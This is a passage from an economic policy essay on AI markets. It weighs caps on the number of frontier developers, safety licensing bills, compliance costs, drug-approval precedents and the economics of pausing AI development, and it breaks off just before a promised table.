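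Two licences would have left only OpenAI and Google in the market. Five would have excluded Anthropic by 0.3 points. A month later, Anthropic briefly held first place on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. That same month, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which would have held one of the five licences. A regulator might have used revenue or computing power as the criterion instead, and an American regulator would not have licensed Mistral or 01.AI. But it would have had trouble identifying xAI as a strong competitor. Vipra and Korinek thought it unclear whether xAI, Meta or Amazon could compete with the two leaders, and xAI's Grok-2 reached third place that August, 17 months after the company was founded.

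First place on the leaderboard changed hands at least four times between March and November 2024, going by the dates in *Concentrating Intelligence*, the later version of the same paper. Anthropic took it from OpenAI in March, Google took it in August, and OpenAI won it back both times. All three companies were already selling models in 2023, so a cap that kept all three would have preserved this contest. The later entrants did not lead in those months, but they gave consumers lower prices and more choice among models ranked below first place.

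### Prices after entry

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, 39 per cent through its own products and 30 per cent through Microsoft's. Google had 7 per cent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what developers charge per token (a word or part of a word), measures the change since then with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Over three years it fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to going from two equal companies to five.

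Over the same period, the price of economy models fell by 47 per cent a year (halving every 1.10 years) and that of mid-tier models by 36 per cent (halving every 1.55 years). Flagship models show no clear price trend, because those that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. But a 2026 flagship does far more than a 2023 one, so buyers get more for the same price per token.

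Some entrants charged nothing for their models. Meta came late to language models, and when it made its first Llama model in early 2023, giving it away was the only way to matter in the market, according to *Concentrating Intelligence*. Users still had to pay for the computers to run it. By November 2024, 20 months after the original GPT-4 set the frontier, Llama 3.1 had overtaken it on the leaderboard, scoring 1,267 against 1,186. OpenAI's best model then scored 1,340. Under the leaderboard's formula, voters would prefer Llama to the original GPT-4 about 61 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's best model to Llama about 60 per cent of the time.

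In October 2026, open-weight models were still close behind closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* finds that they match closed models on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Many users still pay several times as much for closed models. The paper attributes this to the cost of switching and to some buyers' need for a supplier they can hold accountable, which they don't get by downloading a model.

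The incumbents responded with better products as well as lower prices. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months, often shortly after losing first place. The updates cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent, made the model more than three times as fast and let it handle 16 times as much text. After R1's release, American developers also published open-weight models of their own. Use of both open and closed models grew, so the entrants did not take all their business from rivals, though use might have grown without them too.

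Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for tokens from a closed model and can move 40 per cent of the work to an open one at a quarter of the price. It saves $300,000 a year. If threatening to move the rest gets it a 10 per cent discount on the remaining $600,000, it saves another $60,000. Under a cap that kept the open model off the market, the business would lose both savings, less what it would have spent on switching.

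Under a cap, a business that can't switch would lose only the discount, and it may not be getting one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, finds that models priced 10 per cent lower get only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Open models on the service handle high-volume, low-value work, while OpenAI and Anthropic handle the more valuable work at higher prices. The figure probably understates how buyers would respond to a price cut on a given model, because the study compares different models and the cheaper ones are often weaker. If demand is that insensitive to price, a cap that raised prices would hardly reduce use. Most of what consumers lost would go to the developers, and total surplus would barely change.

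In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited observers who thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. By early 2026 Anthropic had more rivals, yet it charged well above its serving costs. A shortage of capacity may explain part of that margin, but it still suggests that open-weight entrants hold down the price of routine work more than the price of the best models.

### Chips, algorithms or rivals

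Prices would have fallen even without new companies, because chips and algorithms were improving. *Concentrating Intelligence* reports that over 15 years the computing used to train leading models grew 4.1-fold a year, while spending on it grew 3.09-fold, so a unit of computing became about 25 per cent cheaper each year. By a rough calculation, the improvement in chips alone would have lowered the OECD's quality-adjusted price index from 100 to 53 over the 27 months it covers. The index actually fell to about 20.

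Competition could account for part of the remaining fall. If customers' total spending stays the same whatever the price, companies in Cournot competition charge N/(N − 1) times their unit cost, where N is the number of companies. That is twice the cost with two companies and 1.25 times with five, so going from two to five would lower the index from 53 to 33. The rest of the drop, from 33 to 20, would be due to better algorithms. A different demand curve would give a different split, and concentration fell over a somewhat different period than the index did.

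*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tries to separate the causes of falling prices by date. It finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024, and interprets this as a shift from technology to competition as the main driver. Its statistical test shows when the trend changed, but not why. Grok-2 came out three months after the change and R1 eight months after, so neither caused it, though earlier entrants may have.

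DeepSeek is hard to classify because it was both a new company and a source of better methods. The same study puts the gap in training costs between American and Chinese developers at 63-fold. It finds no significant difference in what they pay per unit of computing, so it attributes the gap to better model design. But failing to find a difference does not show there is none, and published training costs usually leave out trial runs. The study also finds that a model that costs 1 per cent more to train sells for about 0.43 per cent more. At that rate, a 63-fold gap in training cost corresponds to a six-fold gap in price, which fits the observation that users of closed models pay several times as much.

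A cap that excluded DeepSeek might also have delayed the discovery of its cost-cutting methods. If a licensed developer had found them six months later, consumers would have lost six months of lower prices. If no licensed developer had looked for them, because none was under pressure to cut costs, the loss would have lasted much longer. We can't tell from price data which would have happened.

### Would the market have shrunk by itself?

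The number of frontier developers may fall even without a government cap. In the first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. The fixed cost of training gives the largest developer the lowest average cost, which is an economy of scale. One model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a company doesn't need to train a separate model for each use, which is an economy of scope. Early leaders have already secured chips, data and researchers that a newcomer must bid for. In the 2024 revision, they added that a developer with a better model can extend its lead by using that model to write the code for the next one.

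The cost of training matters most here because it has roughly tripled every year. In the earlier quantity-competition example, each company paid a fixed cost of 4, and the market could support five companies. If the fixed cost rises 3.09-fold in a year, to 12.4, only two companies can cover it. After another year of the same growth, it reaches 38.2, which even a monopolist can't cover. But if the number of customers grows just as fast, the market can still support five companies. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

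If high costs leave room for only two developers, a cap of three doesn't change how many there are. It can still do harm in a market that has shrunk to one or two companies, because it removes the threat of entry. Without a cap, a monopolist that raises its prices too far invites a well-funded newcomer like xAI. Vipra and Korinek therefore wanted regulators to keep the market contestable, meaning open to newcomers who could undercut the incumbents. A cap closes the market by law, and high compliance costs can have a similar effect. The 2023 paper also suggests regulating the remaining developers' prices, quality and access terms, as governments do with public utilities, and a government that imposed a cap would have even more reason to do so.

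So far the market has not shrunk. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, although GPT-4 was an old model by then, and concentration has fallen since 2023. Korinek and Vipra counter that online platforms also went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before a few companies took over. Network effects helped those companies, since each new user made the service more useful to the others, but Korinek and Vipra find these effects much weaker in AI.

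### Competition among the companies that build on the models

If there are few developers, a government might try to protect consumers further down the supply chain, where other companies turn the models into products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer and two such companies, such as two makers of AI legal assistants. The developer first sets a price for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and a price for use. Each company then decides how much data to prepare and pay to train on, which determines the quality of its product. Finally, the companies set the prices of their products.

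In the model, when the two companies choose the same quality q and price p, demand for each product is 1 + q − p, and consumer surplus is the square of that demand. If quality is 0.5 and the price is 0.8, consumer surplus is 0.49. A rule that makes prices easier to compare might lower the price to 0.7, but the companies would then earn less from each customer and spend less on fine-tuning. If quality falls to 0.45, consumer surplus rises to 0.56. If quality falls to 0.35, consumer surplus drops to 0.42, and consumers are worse off despite the lower price.

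Qian and colleagues show that the effect of tougher price competition on consumers depends on the costs of computing and preparing data. Consumers gain if either cost is high enough. If both are low, companies do a lot of fine-tuning, and tougher price competition makes them cut it so much that consumers lose. Subsidies for computing always raise consumer surplus, but the gain exceeds the cost to the taxpayer only if both costs are low and the subsidy is not too large. Tougher competition on quality, for example through rules against false claims about what a product can do, helps consumers in every case. As computing gets cheaper, rules that toughen price competition may stop helping consumers, and subsidies may become worthwhile.

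The economic model has only one developer, so it doesn't test a cap, but it does show a limit to how much competition among that developer's customers can help consumers. Tougher price competition helps consumers when costs are high, but the developer may respond by charging more for use of its AI model, and so keep part of the benefit.

### Whether rivals make AI safer

Having fewer developers is safer in most of the race models, but there is also a safety case for having more. Buyers who worry about accidents can switch to a more careful developer if there is one, and careless developers that lose enough business this way have a reason to improve. If only one developer is licensed, a dissatisfied hospital or bank can't leave it without giving up the best AI.

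Variety also protects against a shared fault. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 of systemic risk if one model, or a small set of models, runs throughout the economy. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that stops its users' work. If every hospital uses the same model, all of them stop at once in 1 per cent of years. If they are spread evenly over five models with independent faults, some hospitals stop in about 5 per cent of years, but they almost never all stop at once. The expected number of hospital stoppages is the same, but the hospitals still working can take patients from those that stop. Real models share training data and methods, so their faults are not fully independent and the gain is smaller. Variety also doesn't help if a single model can cause a catastrophe, since the risk is then higher with five developers than with one.

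The third part of the case is political. *Concentrating Intelligence* argues that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, a concentrated market could give the companies that control it unprecedented power, well beyond economics. The 2023 version warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency meant to supervise it. A cap adds to this danger because it makes the agency's decisions so valuable. In the earlier example, three companies protected by a cap earned 15 in profits that free entry would have eliminated, and they could spend much of that on keeping the cap. But the 2023 paper accepts, in line with most of the race models, that a concentrated industry may take better account of safety risks.

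In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out when companies will pay for safety if one developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost these companies money through fines or lost reputation. Both the developer and the companies can pay for safety training, which makes accidents rarer. The companies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, when five companies sell fairly similar products (substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), each values a cut in its accident costs 3.7 times as much as the industry as a whole does.

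The comparison is with the best level of safety for the industry, not with a market of fewer companies, so it doesn't show that more competitors mean more safety. The same formulas imply that each of five companies has 36 per cent less to gain from safety than each of two would, because each sells less. Total safety work rises with the number of companies only once the developer does all of it, since its training benefits every customer. Even then, the developer may do too little, because it bargains with each customer over fees and gets only part of what its safety work is worth to them.

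All of this competition is among the developer's customers. Tsoy covers competition between developers only in a sketch in an appendix. In that sketch, customers pay lower fees because they have an alternative supplier, but nobody's spending on safety changes. A cap on developers would therefore raise fees without changing how safe AI is. However, the sketch matches customers with developers before anyone invests in safety. This leaves little room for a developer to win business by being more careful, so the sketch doesn't really test the claim that buyers will leave careless developers.

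Tsoy's main welfare measure also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophic risk. Another appendix adds the harm to consumers. More safety training prevents some accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that training can't prevent. Counting this harm therefore raises the best amount of safety work if most accidents are preventable and may lower it if they are not.

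### Harm that buyers do not pay for

Competition makes models safer only against harms that buyers care about. A travel agency will pay for a model that won't embarrass its customers, but not to protect a hospital that someone else attacks with the same model. The attacker won't pay for that protection either, and wants the model with the fewest safeguards. Having more developers therefore gives careful buyers a better chance of finding a safe model, but also makes it easier for attackers to find an unsafe one.

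Suppose that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of failing to block a certain kind of attack, and that an attacker can try them all. The chance that at least one fails is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five. Open-weight models add to the risk, because the developer can't cut off a user who has already downloaded the model. Entrants that lowered prices for ordinary users may therefore also have raised the risk to other people.

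This supports a limit on developers only if the limit is better than acting on the harm directly. A safety standard that lowered each developer's chance of failure from 10 to 4 per cent would cut the risk with five developers to 18 per cent, slightly below the risk with two developers at 10 per cent, and consumers would keep all five. Liability could work similarly. In Tsoy's model, making the developer liable for harm that nobody currently pays for increases safety work if most accidents are preventable, but moving existing liability from customers to the developer changes nothing, because the developer passes the cost on in higher fees.

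### Developers abroad

A national cap would have excluded fewer of these companies than a worldwide one. An American cap could have stopped xAI, but not DeepSeek or Mistral. American consumers could still have downloaded DeepSeek's models, so they would have kept much of the benefit of cheap AI for routine work. They would have lost the domestic entrants, whose models appeal more to buyers who want a supplier they can hold to account. A national cap would also have improved safety less, because foreign developers would have kept competing and attackers could have used their models.

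If a government also banned foreign models, law-abiding businesses, including those that have already moved work to Chinese models, would lose the cheaper alternative. Developers abroad would keep training models, and an attacker could still download the weights.

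## Licences for frontier developers and the precedent of drug approval

American proposals to license frontier developers would not limit their number. Any company that met a safety standard could get a licence, so a newcomer like xAI could still enter if it could afford to comply. Drug makers have worked under a similar rule since 1938, and economists have estimated what patients lose because of it. Their evidence favours quick review over slow, but it doesn't settle whether to have review at all, and only part of it applies to AI.

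### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do to one based on computing power, according to The Washington Times (2023), but was reluctant to tell a senator which capabilities concerned him. AIwire (2023) reported that some experts applauded the plan and others treated it with disdain.

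Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included licensing in a framework for legislation that September. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. Any number of companies could hold a licence, but each would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report incidents.

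Fixing the number of licences would give each one a scarcity value that it would not have under a safety standard. New York City fixed the number of its taxi medallions, and at their peak they sold for more than $1 million each, because a newcomer could get one only from an existing holder. In the earlier quantity-competition example, each of three companies protected by a cap earns 5 after fixed costs, so a newcomer would pay up to 5 for a licence.

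By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require testing instead of a licence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before selling them. CongressDocket gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations used in training. The fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which lists no action on the bill after it was referred to a committee.

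The FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced in July 2026, would generally let developers release models without first getting permission. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension or restriction could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and renewing it would require new findings. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier to judge whether they control their risks well enough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

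Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The definition doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only what it adds to existing models. In the earlier delay example, a service was worth $120 billion a year to its users, and a new model added $12 billion. A verifier that counts the whole $120 billion would pass the model with up to a 4 per cent yearly chance of a $3 trillion loss, while one that counts only the added $12 billion would allow at most a 0.4 per cent chance.

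The most far-reaching proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Companies would also need authorisation to develop the models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest models of mid-2024.

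*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, so no licence would be available for it. The bill's definition includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so consumers could lose some products altogether. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. After the midterm elections, The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* described it as gaining momentum under an incoming Democratic majority, though it was unclear whether moderates would support it.

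Two other drafts would give the government power to block a model without making every developer wait for approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to combine that power with a duty of care for AI companies. Anthropic's draft would require testing and independent evaluation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both drafts would override some state laws.

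### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) outlines what full approval of frontier models might involve, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first apply for permission to train, describing the model, estimating how its capabilities will develop and showing that security measures are in place. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan a test for each. After training, the developer would run the tests and the regulator would check them. If the model passed, the developer would receive a document setting out how it may deploy the model.

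Approval before training matters because a thief can steal a finished model before it goes on sale, and because the developer may already be using it internally. It also delays the start of training. Writing the list during training adds little delay, so consumers would mainly wait for the permission to train and the final tests. If permission took one month and the tests took two, the total would equal the three-month delay that cost users $3 billion in the earlier example.

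*Certified Safe* treats the burden on new companies as one of the easier obstacles to overcome, because fees from the industry could subsidise those companies. The hardest obstacles include writing a list of safety conditions and proving that a model meets them. Aircraft makers must satisfy thousands of specific conditions, such as giving cabin crew an emergency way into the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, whose dangers depend on what its users ask it to do and on abilities that may appear unexpectedly. A long list of the wrong tests would delay products without making them much safer.

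The alternative to licensing is to let developers release what they like and sue them for any damage. *Certified Safe* doubts that this would be enough, because negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the models well, and a developer that follows ordinary industry practice is unlikely to be held liable. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that nobody could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, though this matters much less for the ordinary faults that courts already handle.

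### How a standard keeps newcomers out

A costly standard reduces the number of companies even if the regulator never refuses a licence. In the earlier example, raising each company's fixed cost from 4 to 9 cuts the number from five to three and consumer surplus from 50 to 40.5. The companies in that example are identical, so it doesn't show how a standard can favour some over others.

Suppose instead that two established companies can each supply a unit for 1 less than a newcomer, with demand and newcomers' costs as before. Without a standard, the market has room for both of them and two newcomers. The table shows what happens if the government requires a safety programme that costs each company 5.

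| Who must comply | Companies | Consumer surplus | Profit of each established company | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Every company | 2 | 37.6 | 9.8 | 57.1 |
| Established companies only | 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When every company must comply, neither newcomer can cover its costs. The established companies gain many of the newcomers' customers, so their profits nearly double even though each spends 5 more. Consumers lose 12.4. Companies in this position would have good reason to ask for regulation, whether or not they believed it made anyone safer.

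Exempting the newcomers protects consumers, and the established companies pay for the safety programme out of their profits. Total surplus is then about 7 lower than when everyone complies, because two more companies incur fixed costs. The exemption also leaves two of the four developers without a safety programme, so if they are as dangerous as the others, the rule fails to address half the risk.

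An exemption can also encourage companies to stay small. If it covered any company selling up to 2.5 units, an established company could cut its sales from 3 to 2.5 to qualify. Its earnings before fixed costs would fall from 9 to 8.75, but it would save 5.

### Thresholds in current law

Current laws on frontier models impose duties on developers but don't make them wait for approval. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. California and New York require published safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois adds independent audits. The laws differ in how they decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

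| Measure | Status | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 training operations |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | More than 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
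| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | More than 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

A revenue threshold of $500 million exempts most newcomers. Anthropic took in that much about every six days in the first half of 2026, so a company of its size cannot stay below the threshold. But a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing would avoid the states' heaviest duties, however dangerous its models. It would also avoid the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, which require both revenue and spending. The EU threshold would cover such a laboratory, but also a small company that trains one large model.

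Compute thresholds can miss a model trained with little compute. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Under these thresholds, consumers would have kept a cheap model that a cap would have excluded, but its risks would have fallen outside the heaviest rules.

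This problem grows as methods improve. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 1.6 × 10^24 in four years. Chips also get cheaper, so more small developers reach any fixed threshold. A regulator may therefore want to raise the threshold to spare small companies and lower it to catch capable models, but under the FRONTIER Act officials could only raise it.

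### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are small next to these revenue thresholds. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several AI models how many hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which would cost $214,000 to $562,000 at $200 an hour. The higher figure is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold. These figures are language models' guesses about an earlier version of the law, not records of actual spending.

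A 2021 study for the European Commission, by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies, estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The estimates are for companies that sell AI for high-risk uses such as hiring. These companies may be quite small, whereas a frontier developer could easily pay such sums. The estimates don't cover approval before training or the continuous outside assessment in the FRONTIER Act.

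Delay probably costs a frontier developer much more than paperwork does. At Anthropic's average revenue in early 2026, a new model that raised sales by 10 per cent would bring in about $270 million more a month, so a month's delay would cost hundreds of times as much as the higher estimate for the RAISE Act. An established company can sell its old models during a review, but a newcomer with nothing else to sell must still pay for staff and chips. A long or unpredictable review would therefore deter new companies more than a requirement to publish a safety plan would.

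### What the drug studies found

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad, amendments in 1962 extended the review period to 180 days and required clinical trials showing that a drug was both safe and effective.

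In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the amendments affected patients. He fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended mainly on the size of the market two years earlier. He used it to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 under the old law. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards, although the model predicted no such fall.

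Peltzman valued the missing drugs by estimating consumer surplus from the demand for new drugs. He weighed that loss against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. If the old law had let through many useless drugs, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

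In 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's measure of consumers' gains and losses, and he defended it in a reply. One difficulty is that doctors can't easily tell from experience whether a drug works, since many patients would have recovered without it. Demand for a drug that does nothing may then stay high, and the method would count some of that demand as a benefit. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing pill the same weight as a cure.

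The other dispute is over how much of the fall the law caused. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug there. Britain also tightened its drug controls in those years, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation. Peltzman's model used only American data, so it could not separate the law's effect from a worldwide decline.

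Thomas later found, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), that research productivity fell severely at smaller American drug companies, while the largest lost little and gained sales from the weaker competition. This matches the row in the table where every company must comply.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues, estimates how much earlier drugs reached the market because of the law and uses sales data to value the extra time. It estimates that consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion and producers $7 billion to $11 billion, and converts the combined gain into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

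The estimate of harm covers drugs that companies submitted under the faster review system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even if faster review caused all of the harm from those drugs, patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life. The gain from faster review was therefore at least 2.5 times the loss. This compares quick and slow review under the same standard of evidence, so it doesn't show that patients would gain from a lower standard. It suggests that a licensing agency for AI should have enough staff to work quickly, and that developers' fees could be a reasonable way to pay for them.

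### Where drugs and AI differ

When a drug causes harm, it mostly harms the people who take it. Patients as a group face both the harm of waiting for a drug and the risk of taking it too soon, so Philipson and Berndt's team could compare years of life gained and lost within one population. With AI, many of the people at risk never use the model. Buyers may learn to avoid bad products, as Peltzman argued, but that doesn't protect non-users. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs when the harm falls on non-users.

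Tests of frontier models are weaker than drug trials. A drug trial measures a defined effect, such as whether blood pressure falls, in patients who resemble those who will later take the drug. It can miss rare side effects, but the company and the agency know what the drug is supposed to do. A frontier model has many uses, and developers cannot safely produce the worst outcomes in a test. A month's delay for AI testing may therefore lower the probability of disaster by less than a month of drug trials would lower the probability of a harmful drug.

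AI models also go out of date much sooner than drugs. The FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, and many drugs then sell for decades. If AI review took 11 months and developers finished a new model every six, customers would always be using models nearly two generations old. In the earlier example, delaying one model by 11 months costs users $11 billion, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a $3 trillion loss by at least one in 270. AI tests should take less time than clinical trials, which can take a decade, and much of the work could carry over to the next model. But a regulator would have to keep reviewing models, because each update might change what they can do.

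### Capture and trust

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that heavy regulation of AI would repeat what he sees in the drug industry, where clinical trials and long reviews protect established companies from newcomers. He also warns that regulatory capture is more likely in a market with few companies. Critics have made similar accusations about the calls for slower AI development in 2026. *Certified Safe* accepts that older and larger producers tend to get quicker approvals and face lighter demands for evidence. But this need not involve improper influence, since an agency may reasonably trust a company whose earlier tests proved reliable.

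AI regulators would be unusually dependent on the industry for expertise. According to a figure cited in *Certified Safe*, about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates work in government. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have guarded against capture with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verifiers to prove their independence and Congress's auditors to report on them every year. However, each developer would hire its own verifier, much as companies that issue bonds hire the agencies that rate them. A verifier might therefore lose a client by finding serious faults, though it could also lose its licence for missing them.

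A shared standard can also help consumers by making safe products easier to recognise. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, neither can charge for being careful, and cautious buyers may avoid both. A test that every developer must pass could bring those buyers into the market. In the example with equal companies, consumers would lose nothing from the standard that leaves three companies if it made each unit worth 1.33 more to them, which is 11 per cent of the most that any buyer would pay above the unit cost. The gain is real only if the certified models are better or buyers had been too suspicious of them. False reassurance would raise demand and leave buyers worse off.

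Frazier agrees that many buyers, especially large companies, would choose the safer of two similar models. He thinks they can do so from published test results, without an agency deciding what may go on sale. Large companies can hire people to read those results, but households would find a simple certificate more useful. A voluntary certificate could give them much of the reassurance of a compulsory one while leaving cheaper uncertified models on sale. The stronger reason to make the standard compulsory is harm to third parties, which buyers have little reason to pay to prevent.

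## The proposed six-month pause and the economics of waiting

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk was among the signatories, according to Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't stop voluntarily.

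The leading developers did not pause, and Musk founded xAI the same month. So nobody can measure the harm a pause would have done or prevented. Economists have used models to work out when delaying a dangerous technology is worthwhile, and the answer depends heavily on what people learn during the delay.

The proposal would have paused training but not the use of existing products. The Future of Life Institute ended its letter by hoping for a "long AI summer" in which people enjoyed the systems they already had. Consumers would have kept ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have continued making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, but consumers would have waited longer for better models. In the earlier invented example, a six-month delay to one new model costs users $6 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $3 trillion loss by at least 0.2 percentage points.

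### Growth against the chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In his first model, advanced AI raises consumption per person by g = 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. The probability of survival is e^(−δT), and if humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption permanently and faces no further danger from AI.

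Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple, v, of a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent. It also puts at risk 1 per cent of something worth six times consumption, which is a cost of 6 per cent. The gain is larger, so society should continue. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives. They should stop when

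v = g/δ

which in this case is 10.

How soon v gets there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit. With δ at 1 per cent, the best choices are as follows.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Probability of extinction |
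|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2 per cent instead, the first year of AI brings a loss of 12 per cent and a gain of only 10, so society should not use it at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the model. In the model, society should use AI only if δ is below about 1.7 per cent, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk from AI that precisely.

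This sensitivity could make a pause valuable. If safety research during a pause lowered δ from 2 per cent to 1, society could use AI for between 2.4 and 40 years instead of not using it at all. Jones doesn't model such research, but he notes in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced further, and only then to make calculations like his.

### How longer lives change the answer

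In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also fall by half. The table shows the highest probability of extinction worth accepting.

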